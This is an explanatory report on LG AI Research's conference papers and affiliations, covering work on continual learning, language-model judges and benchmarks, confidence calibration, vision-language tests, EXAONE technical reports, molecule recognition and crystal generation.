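# LG AI Research's academic publications and conference record

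## Who does the research at LG AI Research?

LG AI Research is the central artificial intelligence laboratory of LG Group, the South Korean conglomerate that includes LG Electronics, LG Chem and LG Display. The group opened it in December 2020. Outside Korea, the laboratory is best known for EXAONE, a family of AI models that it first showed in 2021 and has released with open weights since 2024, so anyone can download and run them. Its staff also publish at the main academic conferences for machine learning (NeurIPS and ICML), computer vision (CVPR) and language (ACL). University researchers co-wrote many of those papers, which makes it harder to tell who did the research.

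LG (2020) announced that the laboratory would do basic research on speech, images, language and data analysis, and solve hard problems from inside the group, such as predicting battery life or finding candidate drugs. Sixteen affiliates took part, with a budget of about 200 billion won over three years. The laboratory sits under LG Management Development Institute, a group-level body, rather than under a company that sells products. Kyunghoon Bae, who had run the AI division at LG Sciencepark, became its first head and planned to have about 100 core researchers by the end of 2021. Industrial work is still central, and Nam (2026), in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*, reported that the laboratory built its newest models for practical problems in manufacturing, science and finance.

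LG Electronics has its own AI researchers, who publish separately from LG AI Research. It also has an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is easy to confuse with LG AI Research; The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Heads to the US in Search of Future AI Talent* (2025) covered its recruiting at CVPR. At ICLR 2024, another large machine-learning conference, LG Electronics presented a method for matching points between two images and another for rebuilding rooms in 3D from photographs. LG's *세계 최고 권위 AI 학회서 '로봇·메타버스 핵심 기술' AI 연구 성과 인정* (2024) credits both to LG Electronics, so neither belongs in LG AI Research's record.

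Four of the companies shared a booth at CVPR 2024, each with its own recruiters, according to LG AI Research's *Taking Steps to Secure Future Talent at Global AI Conference* (2024). People also move between the companies. Yireun Kim, the head of the EXAONE Lab, worked in research at LG Electronics before he joined the laboratory. Jang (2026) noted this in *LG AI연구원, 엑사원·피지컬 AI 전문가 임원 발탁…인재 확보전 대응* when LG promoted him to executive rank in November 2026.

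### How AI conferences sort papers

In AI, conferences fill much of the role that journals fill in other sciences. Authors submit a full paper, several reviewers score it (usually without knowing who wrote it), and senior reviewers decide whether to accept it. ICLR accepts about a quarter of submissions, by LG's account. The accepted papers form the main track, and most of their authors present a poster. A few papers get a spotlight, which means reviewers rated them well above the rest, and fewer still get a full talk, or "oral". According to LG, the cut-off for an oral at ICLR 2024 was the top 1% of submissions.

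Other kinds of paper are judged by different standards. Workshops are small meetings on a single topic, attached to the main conference. Their organisers run their own review, which is generally lighter, and authors often present unfinished work. ACL and its sister conferences also publish "Findings", a companion volume of papers that reviewers thought sound but that did not make the main programme. Demonstration papers describe working systems and go through a separate track.

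Published totals can combine conference and workshop papers. For NeurIPS 2022, LG AI Research's *Delivering a report bringing you to the lively scene at NeurIPS 2022* (2022) listed seven conference papers and, separately, five workshop papers. A year later, The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Demonstrates Leadership with 19 Papers Presented* (2023) gave the laboratory's 2022 figure as 12, which almost certainly combines the two. LG (2021) also grouped them at the laboratory's end-of-year event in 2021, where it presented three papers as examples from leading conferences, including one on composing music that it labelled as a workshop paper.

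Authors name their institutions, or affiliations, under a paper's title. An author with two jobs can name both, and a paper with authors at four institutions normally counts as a whole paper for each. LG AI Research (2022) announced seven papers at CVPR 2022, "including an independent research paper", which suggests that the other six had outside co-authors.

### Honglak Lee and the Ann Arbor centre

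Honglak Lee is the most prominent person with two affiliations. According to his University of Michigan home page, he studied physics and computer science at Seoul National University and took his doctorate at Stanford in 2010 under Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning. He has taught at Michigan since that year. His main subject is representation learning, which involves getting neural networks to find the useful features of images or sounds so that engineers don't have to design them by hand. He also worked as a research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Much of his reputation predates LG. His 2013 paper on teaching robots where to grip objects won a test-of-time award a decade later, according to the University of Michigan's *Honglak Lee receives RSS 2023 Test-of-Time Award* (2023).

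LG hired Lee in December 2020 as Chief Scientist of AI, a new post responsible for basic technology and long-term strategy. He kept his professorship. In March 2022 the laboratory opened its first overseas site, headed by Lee, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, a short way from his university office. LG AI Research had signed a memorandum of understanding with the university's College of Engineering in February, and signed a Master Research Agreement in March to support joint projects. Nine Michigan professors came to the opening, and the laboratory held a recruitment session for the university's graduate students the next day.

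Moontae Lee, a professor at the University of Illinois, shared the leadership. He has a doctorate from Cornell and works on machine learning and language. LG (2022) announced that he had joined earlier that year to run the Fundamental Research Lab. Ann Arbor was part of a wider effort to work with universities. LG (2022) reported that the laboratory set up a joint centre with Seoul National University in the same month.

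The Ann Arbor centre began with four topics: deep reinforcement learning, 3D scene understanding, reasoning with large language models, and bias and fairness. A later job advertisement, LG AI Research's *Research Scientist (Global AI Center, Ann Arbor)*, lists only two: AI agents that carry out tasks for people in complex environments, and cheaper, better training for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other systems build. The duties include publishing at top conferences. In its advertisement for engineers, LG AI Research also asks them to write scientific articles.

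It is hard to tell which work the centre has produced. A group photograph from the opening identifies three researchers on the American staff (Yunseok Jang, Sungryull Sohn and Lajanugen Logeswaran), so the best candidates are papers on which they or Honglak Lee list LG AI Research as an affiliation. ViLP, a test of models that answer questions about images, meets this criterion because Honglak Lee is one of its authors. BiGGen Bench, a test of language models, is harder to attribute. Moontae Lee spoke for it in a 2025 LG announcement as head of the Superintelligence Lab, but his title doesn't show which country the work was done in.

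The affiliation lines are little help in locating authors, who can write just "LG AI Research" with no city. LG's list for NeurIPS 2022 has only titles. Neither the centre's headcount nor its share of the laboratory's papers appears to be public.

In July 2025 the laboratory made Honglak Lee and Woohyung Lim its co-heads. According to the Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads*, Lee continues to run research in the United States and look for talent abroad, while Lim, a specialist in machine learning and speech recognition who joined LG Electronics in 2019, runs the institute in Korea and the services it builds on EXAONE. Lee still held the title in September 2026, when Kang photographed him on stage at the laboratory's annual event (*대담 나누는 이홍락·조지 카메론*, 2026).

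### The "top 10" claim

LG often describes Lee as one of the world's top ten AI scholars. In the founding announcement, it claimed that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had chosen him in 2013 as one of the world's top 10 AI researchers. The Korean text from LG (2020) makes the same claim, so this wasn't a translation error. By the time the Ann Arbor centre opened, the ranking appeared without a source, and The Asia Business Daily repeated it in 2025, also without one.

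In 2013, IEEE's magazine *Intelligent Systems* included Lee, then an assistant professor, in a list of ten promising newcomers. Zeng (2013), in *AI's 10 to Watch*, introduced them as "young stars" who had all finished their doctorates in the previous five years. Lee's supervisor, Andrew Ng, had held a doctorate for too long to qualify, as had nearly every other established researcher in the field.

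Senior researchers sent in nominations for AI's 10 to Watch, an award committee voted on a short list, and the magazine's boards made the final decision (Zeng, 2013). MIT News' *Three from CSAIL named to AI's 10 to Watch list* (2013) called the winners "rising stars". The magazine described the next group as "young AI scientists" in *AI's 10 to Watch* (2016).

LG's claim very probably comes from this list, since the organisation, year and number all match. Lee's University of Michigan biography uses the award's proper name and mentions no other top-ten selection. No known source ranks him among the ten best AI researchers in the world.

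### Two early partnerships

LG's work with the University of Toronto began before the laboratory was founded. In June 2020 a joint team from Toronto and LG Sciencepark won a continual learning contest at CVPR against a field of 79 teams, LG (2020) reported. In continual learning, a model has to learn new things one after another without losing the old ones, which neural networks do badly. A network trained on cats and dogs, then on cars and trucks, will tend to forget the cats and dogs.

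The laboratory's first two conference papers, at AAAI in February 2021, came out of this partnership. One was about explaining the decisions of image classifiers. The other, *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value* (Shim, Mai and colleagues, 2020), dealt with forgetting. Four of its six authors listed Toronto as their affiliation and two listed LG AI Research, which also funded the work.

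A common remedy for forgetting is rehearsal. The system keeps a small store of old images and mixes a few of them into each new batch. But which few? Shim and colleagues scored the stored images with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are images and the winnings are correct classifications. The value of image $i$ among $N$ images is

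$$s(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq I\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

where $I$ is the full set of images, $S$ is any group that leaves out image $i$, and $v$ measures how well a model does after training on a group. In words: add the image to every possible group of the others, see how much it helps each time, and average. Doing this directly would mean training a model on each of up to $2^N$ groups, which is hopeless. The team used a known shortcut for classifiers that label an image by looking at its nearest neighbours, where the work grows only as $N \log N$.

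Each stored image then gets two Shapley values, one measured against other old images and one against the incoming batch. The system subtracts the second from the first and rehearses the images with the highest results. These images represent their old class well but are also close to new images of a different class, where the model is most likely to mistake one class for the other.

The gains were largest when the model could store few images. On Mini-ImageNet, whose 100 classes the model learned ten at a time, accuracy with 1,000 stored images rose from 8.7% for the best rival method (plain random rehearsal) to 12.2%, a relative gain of 40%. With 5,000 stored images, the relative gain shrank to about 10%. The problem remained far from solved, since a model that could go over all the data several times in mixed order reached 42.4%.

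LG (2021) reported in the body of its announcement that learning performance improved by "up to 40%", which matches the paper. In the headline, it claimed that memory use fell by 40% with no loss of performance, a result that does not appear in the paper. The paper's results do partly support the idea, though. With 1,000 stored images, the new method did slightly better on Mini-ImageNet than random rehearsal did with 2,000 (12.2% against 11.8%). It did slightly worse in the same comparison on CIFAR-100, another standard image set.

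The second partnership came through Lee himself. Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) presented *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* at ICML seven months after the laboratory opened. In reinforcement learning, a program, or "agent", learns by trial and error from rewards. If the only reward is at the end of a maze, the agent can spend most of its training wandering back and forth and learn almost nothing.

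The idea is to discourage detours. Between one reward and the next, the best possible behaviour never takes a longer route than it has to, and the authors proved that ruling out such detours doesn't rule out the best behaviour (with extra assumptions for tasks that combine chance and several goals). Finding the shortest route through a whole maze may be as hard as the original task, so they check only short stretches of $k$ steps. A second neural network learns to judge whether the agent could have reached its present position from where it stood $k$ steps ago in fewer than $k$ steps. If it could have, and it collected no reward on the way, it pays a penalty. The agent then maximises

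$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the detour penalty, $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters, and $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less.

Sohn and colleagues compared this method with a standard learning algorithm and with methods that give the agent a bonus for visiting new places. It did best on all four tasks in a simple grid world and best overall in 3D mazes, where it beat even a method that had access to the agent's exact coordinates. It also did best on five of six Atari games. The theory would predict the exception, *Ms. Pacman*, because rewards in that game are frequent and detours matter less. The evidence is decent but limited, because the researchers chose the six games themselves and each result outside the grid world averages only four runs.

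LG included the paper in its 2021 review of the laboratory's basic research, with Sohn as the presenter. On the title page, Sohn and Honglak Lee each listed both LG AI Research and the University of Michigan as affiliations. The other four authors came from Michigan, Yonsei University and Microsoft Research. Sohn's contact address was at Michigan. The authors thanked the US National Science Foundation and the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies for funding, and did not list LG as a funder.

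## What has it found about language and vision models?

LG AI Research builds its own language models, and several of its best-known papers on language and vision are about testing models. The most prominent, BiGGen Bench, presents a test for language models and won Best Paper at NAACL 2025, the conference of ACL's North American branch. LG reported that the conference chose it from more than 1,400 accepted papers.

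### BiGGen Bench

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but a model that picks the right option may not be able to write a good answer. Written answers are much harder to grade. Human marking is slow, so researchers often have a strong model such as GPT-4 rate each answer for a broad quality like "helpfulness". But people disagree about what counts as helpful, and a broad criterion can overlook what a particular question is meant to test.

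*The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives every item its own marking guide. Each item has a prompt, a reference answer and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. On one maths problem, the judge checks whether the working substitutes x, y and z several times to reduce the number 560. On a question about a story, the judge checks whether the answer predicts that Emma will talk Max out of breaking a castle by reminding him of his own experience.

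The test has 765 items in 77 tasks. They cover nine abilities: following instructions, sticking to supplied material ("grounding"), planning, reasoning, improving a draft, safety, working out what other people think ("theory of mind"), using tools, and handling several languages. Eighteen of the authors and native speakers of ten languages wrote the first items by hand, and the team kept 385. GPT-4 then wrote as many again in the same style, and the authors checked each other's items and threw out five. (Kyungjae Lee (2025), in *[NAACL 2025 Best Paper Award] BiGGen Bench*, gave the total as 775 in one place and 765 in another. The paper has 765.)

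To test whether model judges score answers as people do, the team had people score 3,236 answers and compared their scores with those of five model judges. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when there is no linear relationship. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.623 with the human scores, and a majority vote of all five judges reached 0.627. On theory of mind, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was lower, at 0.478.

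Kyungjae Lee, one of the LG authors, described the 0.623 correlation as "strong consistency with human judgment", which is generous. It means the judge's scores account for about 39% of the variation in human scores. That is good enough to compare models over hundreds of answers, where random errors mostly cancel out, but the score for any single answer is unreliable.

Two model judges' scores matched people's more closely when the judges used each item's own marking guide instead of general criteria. An open judge with the guides also matched people more closely than GPT-4 Turbo did without them. Long answers got little advantage, although model judges are known to favour them. Across 78,795 judgments by GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation between length and score was 0.05.

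Kim and colleagues then ran 103 models through the test. Bigger models did better, as expected. Size explained 47% of the variation in performance among base models, which have only learned to predict text, but only 22% among open chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, so the later training probably matters a great deal. Open models came closest to commercial ones on safety and instruction following, and were furthest behind in multilingual work and reasoning. These results all describe models from 2024 or earlier. A Stanford database, AIMS's *BiGGen-Bench*, still lists the test as unsaturated, meaning models have room to improve, but it also covers only 103 models, apparently the original ones.

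LG evaluated its own EXAONE 3.5 model on a test it had helped write, and Kyungjae Lee reported an average score of 4.189 out of 5. He called this top-tier among recent models that don't reason at length.

The 32 authors came from eight institutions: KAIST (a Korean science and technology university), LG AI Research, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, MIT, Yonsei, the University of Washington and the University of Illinois Chicago. Twenty-one listed KAIST and three listed LG AI Research, and two of those three also listed a university. The lead author, Seungone Kim, listed Carnegie Mellon but did the work as an intern at LG. The authors thanked the Korean government for part of the funding.

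### Prometheus 2, an open judge

The owners of commercial judges charge for every answer and can change the models without warning, and a company may not want to send them private text. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) released *Prometheus 2*, a judge that anyone can download and keep. Six institutions, including LG AI Research and KAIST, shared the work, and Seungone Kim was again an LG intern.

A judge can either score one answer from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two. Most earlier open judges could do only one of these. The team trained two copies of the same open model, one for each job, and then combined them by averaging their weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In its simplest form, this is

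$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\alpha\,\theta_d+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

where $\theta_d$ holds the weights of the copy that scores, $\theta_p$ those of the copy that compares, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. (The released judge uses a refinement called DARE-Linear.) It sounds too crude to work, but the merged judge beat one that had trained on both jobs at once.

The training data for scoring consisted of 100,000 marked answers, five of different quality for each of 20,000 prompts. To make training data for comparing answers, the team paired the five answers to each prompt in all ten possible ways, which gave 200,000 pairs. GPT-4 wrote comments comparing the two answers in each pair.

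On a set of answers that people had also marked, the larger Prometheus 2 reached a correlation of 0.555 with the human scores, compared with 0.449 for its best predecessor and 0.679 for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Its scores correlated much more strongly with those of an even older GPT-4, at 0.898, so it seems to have learned to score more like GPT-4 than like people. On BiGGen Bench, its average correlation with human scores was 0.471. After further training on GPT-4's marking, it reached 0.577, level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

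The Indian developers of a small Hindi and English model reported in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) that they ran the Prometheus evaluation software with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge instead of a Prometheus model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo had agreed less well with people than Prometheus 2 did.

Model judges can be biased in other ways, which LG researchers and academic partners studied in a paper at EMNLP 2025.

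### Instructions and culture

DIM-Bench, from ACL 2025, tests whether a model can distinguish its task from the text it is asked to work on. If a user asks for a translation of a question, a model that confuses the two will answer the question instead. Even strong models made this kind of mistake.

The laboratory also won the 2024 Social Impact Award at NAACL for *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*. The study found that models knew the everyday assumptions of some cultures much better than those of others. According to the University of Michigan's *CSE researchers receive Social Impact Award at NAACL 2024*, the paper was the only winner among more than 800.

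Michigan researchers did the work with Lajanugen Logeswaran and Moontae Lee of LG and Soujanya Poria of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Michigan counted Honglak Lee, another co-author, as one of its professors. Logeswaran (2024), in *[NAACL 2024 Social Impact Award] Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations* presented the study as joint work by LG AI Research and Michigan, which seems fair.

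### Does the model know when it's wrong?

Language models tend to sound certain about everything, which makes it hard to know which answers to doubt. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) showed that reasoning models indicate more accurately how likely their answers are to be right. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, trying alternatives and going back when something looks wrong.

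The researchers asked each model to answer a question and then place its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). One of their three measures of calibration was expected calibration error. For each band, they took the gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

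$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that were right and $\text{conf}_b$ is the stated confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them, its confidence is 95% but only 60 answers (75%) are correct, a gap of 0.20. On the other 20, its confidence is 65% and 13 answers (65%) are correct, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

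A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. So the team also measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one (AUROC), and the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (the Brier score).

The researchers tested six reasoning models against non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. One pair was LG's own, EXAONE Deep and EXAONE 3.5. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets: two sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) and the maths and non-maths parts of two harder multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

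The trivia results are the most informative, because long reasoning barely helps a model recall a fact. On TriviaQA, an ordinary Qwen model and a reasoning version of it were about equally accurate (71.8% and 72.7%), but the reasoning version had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. LG's EXAONE Deep improved less on the model it was built on, with a calibration error of 0.104 compared with 0.130, and was slightly less accurate.

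In the three exceptions, the ordinary model was better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the multiple-choice format. If a model's own answer isn't among the options, that strongly suggests the answer is wrong, and the ordinary models lowered their confidence from 95% to 85% in response.

To see which part of the reasoning mattered, the team took the text one reasoning model had written and removed one element at a time, using GPT-4.1 for most of the edits. The reasoning model then gave a new answer and confidence level based on the edited text.

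| What the model had to go on | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without explicit thoughts about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.359 |

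Removing the alternatives and backtracking did about as much damage as removing all the reasoning, though accuracy barely changed. This makes sense, since an edit that keeps only the steps leading to the final answer also deletes the model's reasons for doubting it. Explicit thoughts about confidence mattered much less. The experiment is convincing evidence of where the doubt comes from, but it covered only one model and relied on another model to make the edits. The authors checked 100 examples of each type of edit by hand and found that over 90% met their requirements.

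Two other experiments fit this explanation. Ordinary models became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of the slower style. GLM-4, for example, went from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning didn't reliably help. Even the better models rarely reported confidence below 55%, so their stated confidence still often fails to show when they are mostly guessing.

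Six of the nine authors, including Yireun Kim, listed LG AI Research as an affiliation, a larger share than in BiGGen Bench. The first author, Dongkeun Yoon of KAIST, did the work as an LG intern.

### Do vision models look at the picture?

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. When asked the shape of the ball in a photo of a football, it can answer "sphere" without using the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a test designed to detect this.

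Each of its 300 questions comes with three pictures. Only one matches the answer that most people would guess from the words alone, so the model has to use the image to answer correctly for the other two. In one picture, for example, a football is shaped like a ring doughnut. A sentence before the question also nudges the model towards the obvious answer. Pictures like these are very rare, so the team made them with image generators, sometimes producing hundreds before one fitted.

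The researchers checked the design by giving GPT-4o the questions without any pictures. It correctly answered 92% of the guessable questions and none of the others. People who saw the pictures scored 98% on the questions that need them. GPT-4o with pictures scored 66%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70%. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

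Some of the low scores were due to the format of the answers. The test accepts only one-word answers, and Cambrian-8B, an open model, often wrote more. It scored 8.67%, but the authors read its rejected answers, found that many were right, and put its real accuracy at about 48%. The nudging sentence misled some weaker models, but GPT-4o unexpectedly did worse without it, at 56%. The authors suggest that the sentence had helped GPT-4o focus on what the question was about.

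They also proposed a remedy, Image-DPO. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of good and bad answers to the same question. A vision model can often tell which answer is bad from the wording, so it learns nothing about looking. Image-DPO keeps the question and answer the same and spoils the picture instead, by blurring it, turning it into coarse blocks or changing what it shows. The model trains to minimise

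$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{spoiled}})\big)\big]$$

where $r_{\text{good}}$ is the probability the model gives to the answer when it sees the good picture, divided by the probability an earlier copy of the model gives it, and $r_{\text{spoiled}}$ is the same ratio for the spoiled picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the model grows more confident in the answer when it sees the good picture and less confident when it sees the spoiled one. The words are identical in both cases, so only the picture can make the difference. The model makes much of its own training data, by choosing how to generate or edit images and then writing questions about them.

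Image-DPO produced small gains. It raised the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 29.7% to 34.2% on ViLP, while ordinary DPO on the same kind of data raised it to 31.3%. Adding corrupted images to ordinary DPO gave 31%, which suggests that the new objective matters, not just the extra data. Image-DPO also reduced how often models described objects that weren't there. Cambrian-8B gained the most, from 8.7% to 20.8%, but some of that may come from answering in one word more often.

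The authors came from the University of Michigan and LG AI Research, which funded the work. LG's report lists the paper under "ACML 2025". ACML is a real conference, but this is probably a misprint for ICML, because the authors posted the paper in January 2025, when ICML took submissions.

MASH-VLM, from CVPR 2025, deals with a similar failure in video. A model shown a boxing ring may describe boxing even if nobody is fighting, or may describe a ring that isn't there because two people are boxing in a library. The method handles scene and movement information more separately, so one is less likely to distort the other.

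WaRPAD, from NeurIPS 2025, detects AI-generated images without training a detector on examples of them. It alters the fine detail in many small crops of an image and measures how much an existing vision model's internal representation changes.

L-Verse, from CVPR 2022, was a single model that could both generate images from captions and write captions for images. This now routine combination was unusual at the time.

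### The EXAONE technical reports

LG AI Research describes its own models in technical reports that it posts online. Conferences don't review or accept these reports, so they don't count towards conference totals. Unlike conference papers, the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) and the *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026) give only the laboratory's name on their title pages and list individual contributors in an appendix.

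The first of these, from January 2026, covers a large language model and gives scores for knowledge, maths, coding, tool use, following instructions, Korean, other languages and safety. The second, from April, covers LG's first vision-language model with open weights, which it built for industrial use. Both leave out details that outside researchers need. Researchers who used K-EXAONE to simulate answers to a Korean survey noted in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) that LG hadn't disclosed the model's knowledge cutoff. That makes it harder to judge whether the model could have seen a survey's results during training.

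The newest report appears to be the one on K-EXAONE 2.0, a model released on 31 July 2026. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0* page lists the report alongside the model. This time LG gave a knowledge cutoff, the second quarter of 2025. According to LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, the model has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, or "experts". For each token (a word or part of a word), the model uses eight of them, plus one that is always on. It can take in about 262,000 tokens at once, and its licence allows commercial use.

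In its own tests, LG AI Research reported an average of 70.1 across 24 benchmarks, up from 63.3 for the first K-EXAONE. LG also ran the tests of K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version that it opened to outside developers in November. Hwang (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, reported LG's claim that a combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. That score can't be the July average of 70.1 on the same scale, because a 70% rise would put it well above 100.

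## What has it contributed to chemistry, materials and factory control?

LG AI Research has worked for years on software that reads drawings of molecules and on models that propose new materials. Chemists publish most new molecules as drawings, which are hard for computers to learn from. For example, a text search for "ethanol" in a patent will miss a drawing of it.

### Reading molecules from a page

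Optical chemical structure recognition turns a drawing of a molecule into a list of its atoms and the bonds between them. This is hard because chemists leave a lot out of their drawings. For example, they usually draw ethanol as two lines that meet at an angle, with "OH" at one end. The two carbon atoms have no labels, so the software has to infer one from the corner and the other from the loose end.

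The early programs, which go back to at least the 1990s, followed fixed rules. According to *MolScribe* (2022), they usually converted the image to black and white, thinned the lines, traced them, and read labels such as "OH" with ordinary character-recognition software. They then worked out the bonds from the length, width, spacing and direction of the lines. Two close parallel lines, for instance, meant a double bond.

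Later neural networks took in the whole drawing and wrote the molecule as a string of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol, much as a captioning system describes a photograph. In *CEDe*, Hormazabal, Park and colleagues (2022) objected that these networks needed millions of training images just to match the old programs.

The team went back to finding the parts of the molecule first, but used a neural network to do it. The network puts a labelled box around each part, and a second step joins the parts into a structure. The network needs labelled examples to learn from, so the paper's main contribution was a dataset of more than 700,000 boxes curated by experts, plus a million synthetic images. Models trained this way matched or beat the captioning approach with a hundredth as many training examples.

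LG (2022) claimed that the technology beat existing AI models "by more than a factor of one hundred" in recognition rate and efficiency. In the paper, the factor of one hundred is a reduction in the number of training examples needed. A recognition rate could be more than a hundred times another model's only if the other model recognized fewer than 1% of drawings correctly.

NeurIPS accepted the paper in its Datasets and Benchmarks Track, which is separate from the main track. The work seems largely in-house, since LG's listing marks only one of the 11 authors, Jaegul Choo of KAIST, as external.

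A recogniser like this still needs someone to cut each drawing out of the page. LG built MolMole to take whole PDF documents instead (Jo, 2025). One module, ViDetect, finds the molecules on each page. ViReact identifies the reactants and products in reaction diagrams, and ViMore converts each drawing into a structure.

To test it, the laboratory labelled 550 pages with the position of every molecule, the parts of each reaction, and a MOLfile (a standard text file of atoms and bonds) for each structure. It also devised a score for whole pages, because tests on ready-cropped drawings don't measure how many molecules a system misses. For example, if software finds 95% of the molecules and reads 90% of those correctly, it recovers about 86% of the molecules on the page.

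LG AI Research's *MolMole* paper reports that MolMole outperformed existing toolkits on this test and on public datasets. The public dataset results are better evidence, since LG wrote the software, the test and the scoring rule. The comparison also left out a strong rival, *MolParser* (Fang, 2025), which used the captioning approach with a training set that was probably the largest of its kind and reported beating other methods in most settings. The existence of such a large training set makes needing less data a smaller advantage.

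### Generating crystals

A crystal is a small box of atoms that repeats in every direction. To describe one, a model has to give the shape of the box, the elements in it and the position of each atom. Most current generators start with random values for all of these and gradually turn them into a plausible crystal. In a flow model, a neural network learns which way to move at each moment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v(x,t)$$

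where $x$ is the unfinished crystal, $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), and $v$ is the network's output.

In *Multimodal Crystal Flow*, an ICML paper, Seong, Ahn and colleagues (2026) present MCFlow, a single model that can both invent crystals and predict how a known formula such as TiO₂ will arrange itself. These jobs normally need separate models. MCFlow uses one time variable for a crystal's elements and another for its structure. To invent a crystal, it runs both from 0 to 1. To predict the structure of a known formula, it holds the elements' variable at 1 and runs only the other. The paper describes the results as "competitive" with those of specialised models on two standard datasets.

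In July 2026 LG announced that its materials generation technology had "ranked second globally" on LeMat-GenBench (LG AI Research, *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research*, 2026). The announcement didn't name the model, but it was very likely MCFlow. LG announced the ranking at the conference that accepted the MCFlow paper, and quoted the head of its Materials Intelligence Lab. SEMI (2026), a semiconductor industry association, lists the lab's head as Sehui Han, who is one of MCFlow's four authors.

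Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-GenBench*, set out how the benchmark works. Each model submits about 2,500 crystals, and software throws out the physically impossible ones, such as those with atoms almost on top of each other. It then checks whether each survivor is unique (not a repeat of another submission by the same model) and novel (absent from a database of about five million structures). Stability depends on energy:

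$$E_{\text{hull}}=E_{\text{crystal}}-E_{\text{rivals}}$$

Both energies are per atom, and $E_{\text{rivals}}$ is the lowest energy that the same atoms could reach as any known material or mixture of materials. A crystal counts as stable if the difference is zero or less, and as metastable if it is above zero but no more than 0.1 electronvolts. A metastable crystal might last even though its atoms could reach a lower energy in another form, as diamond does. These labels are predictions, because the energies are averages from three machine-learning models that approximate quantum calculations.

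LG described LeMaterial's *LeMat-GenBench* benchmark as covering stability, novelty and diversity. By default, its leaderboard ranks models by the share of their crystals that are unique, novel and either stable or metastable. It reports diversity, for example in the elements and symmetries a model uses, in separate columns.

*Orbitol* (2026), a paper on a rival generator, recorded the leaderboard on 6 October 2026. These were the top six models trained on MP-20, a standard set of about 45,000 known crystals:

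| Model | Relaxed before submission? | Novel | Unique, novel and stable | Unique, novel and stable or metastable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystalite | Yes | 53.2% | 1.5% | 24.1% |
| Chemeleon2 | No | 71.6% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| MCFlow | Yes | 52.2% | 0.7% | 19.6% |
| OMatG | Yes | 51.2% | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| MiAD | Yes | 40.2% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| MatterGen | Yes | 70.5% | 0.2% | 15.2% |

"Relaxed" means that the developers let the atoms settle into a lower-energy arrangement before submitting the structures. This can matter a lot, so *GEODE* (Lou and Ganose, 2026) reports its own generator's results with and without relaxation. The metastable share rose from 11.9% to 16.4% when the structures were relaxed.

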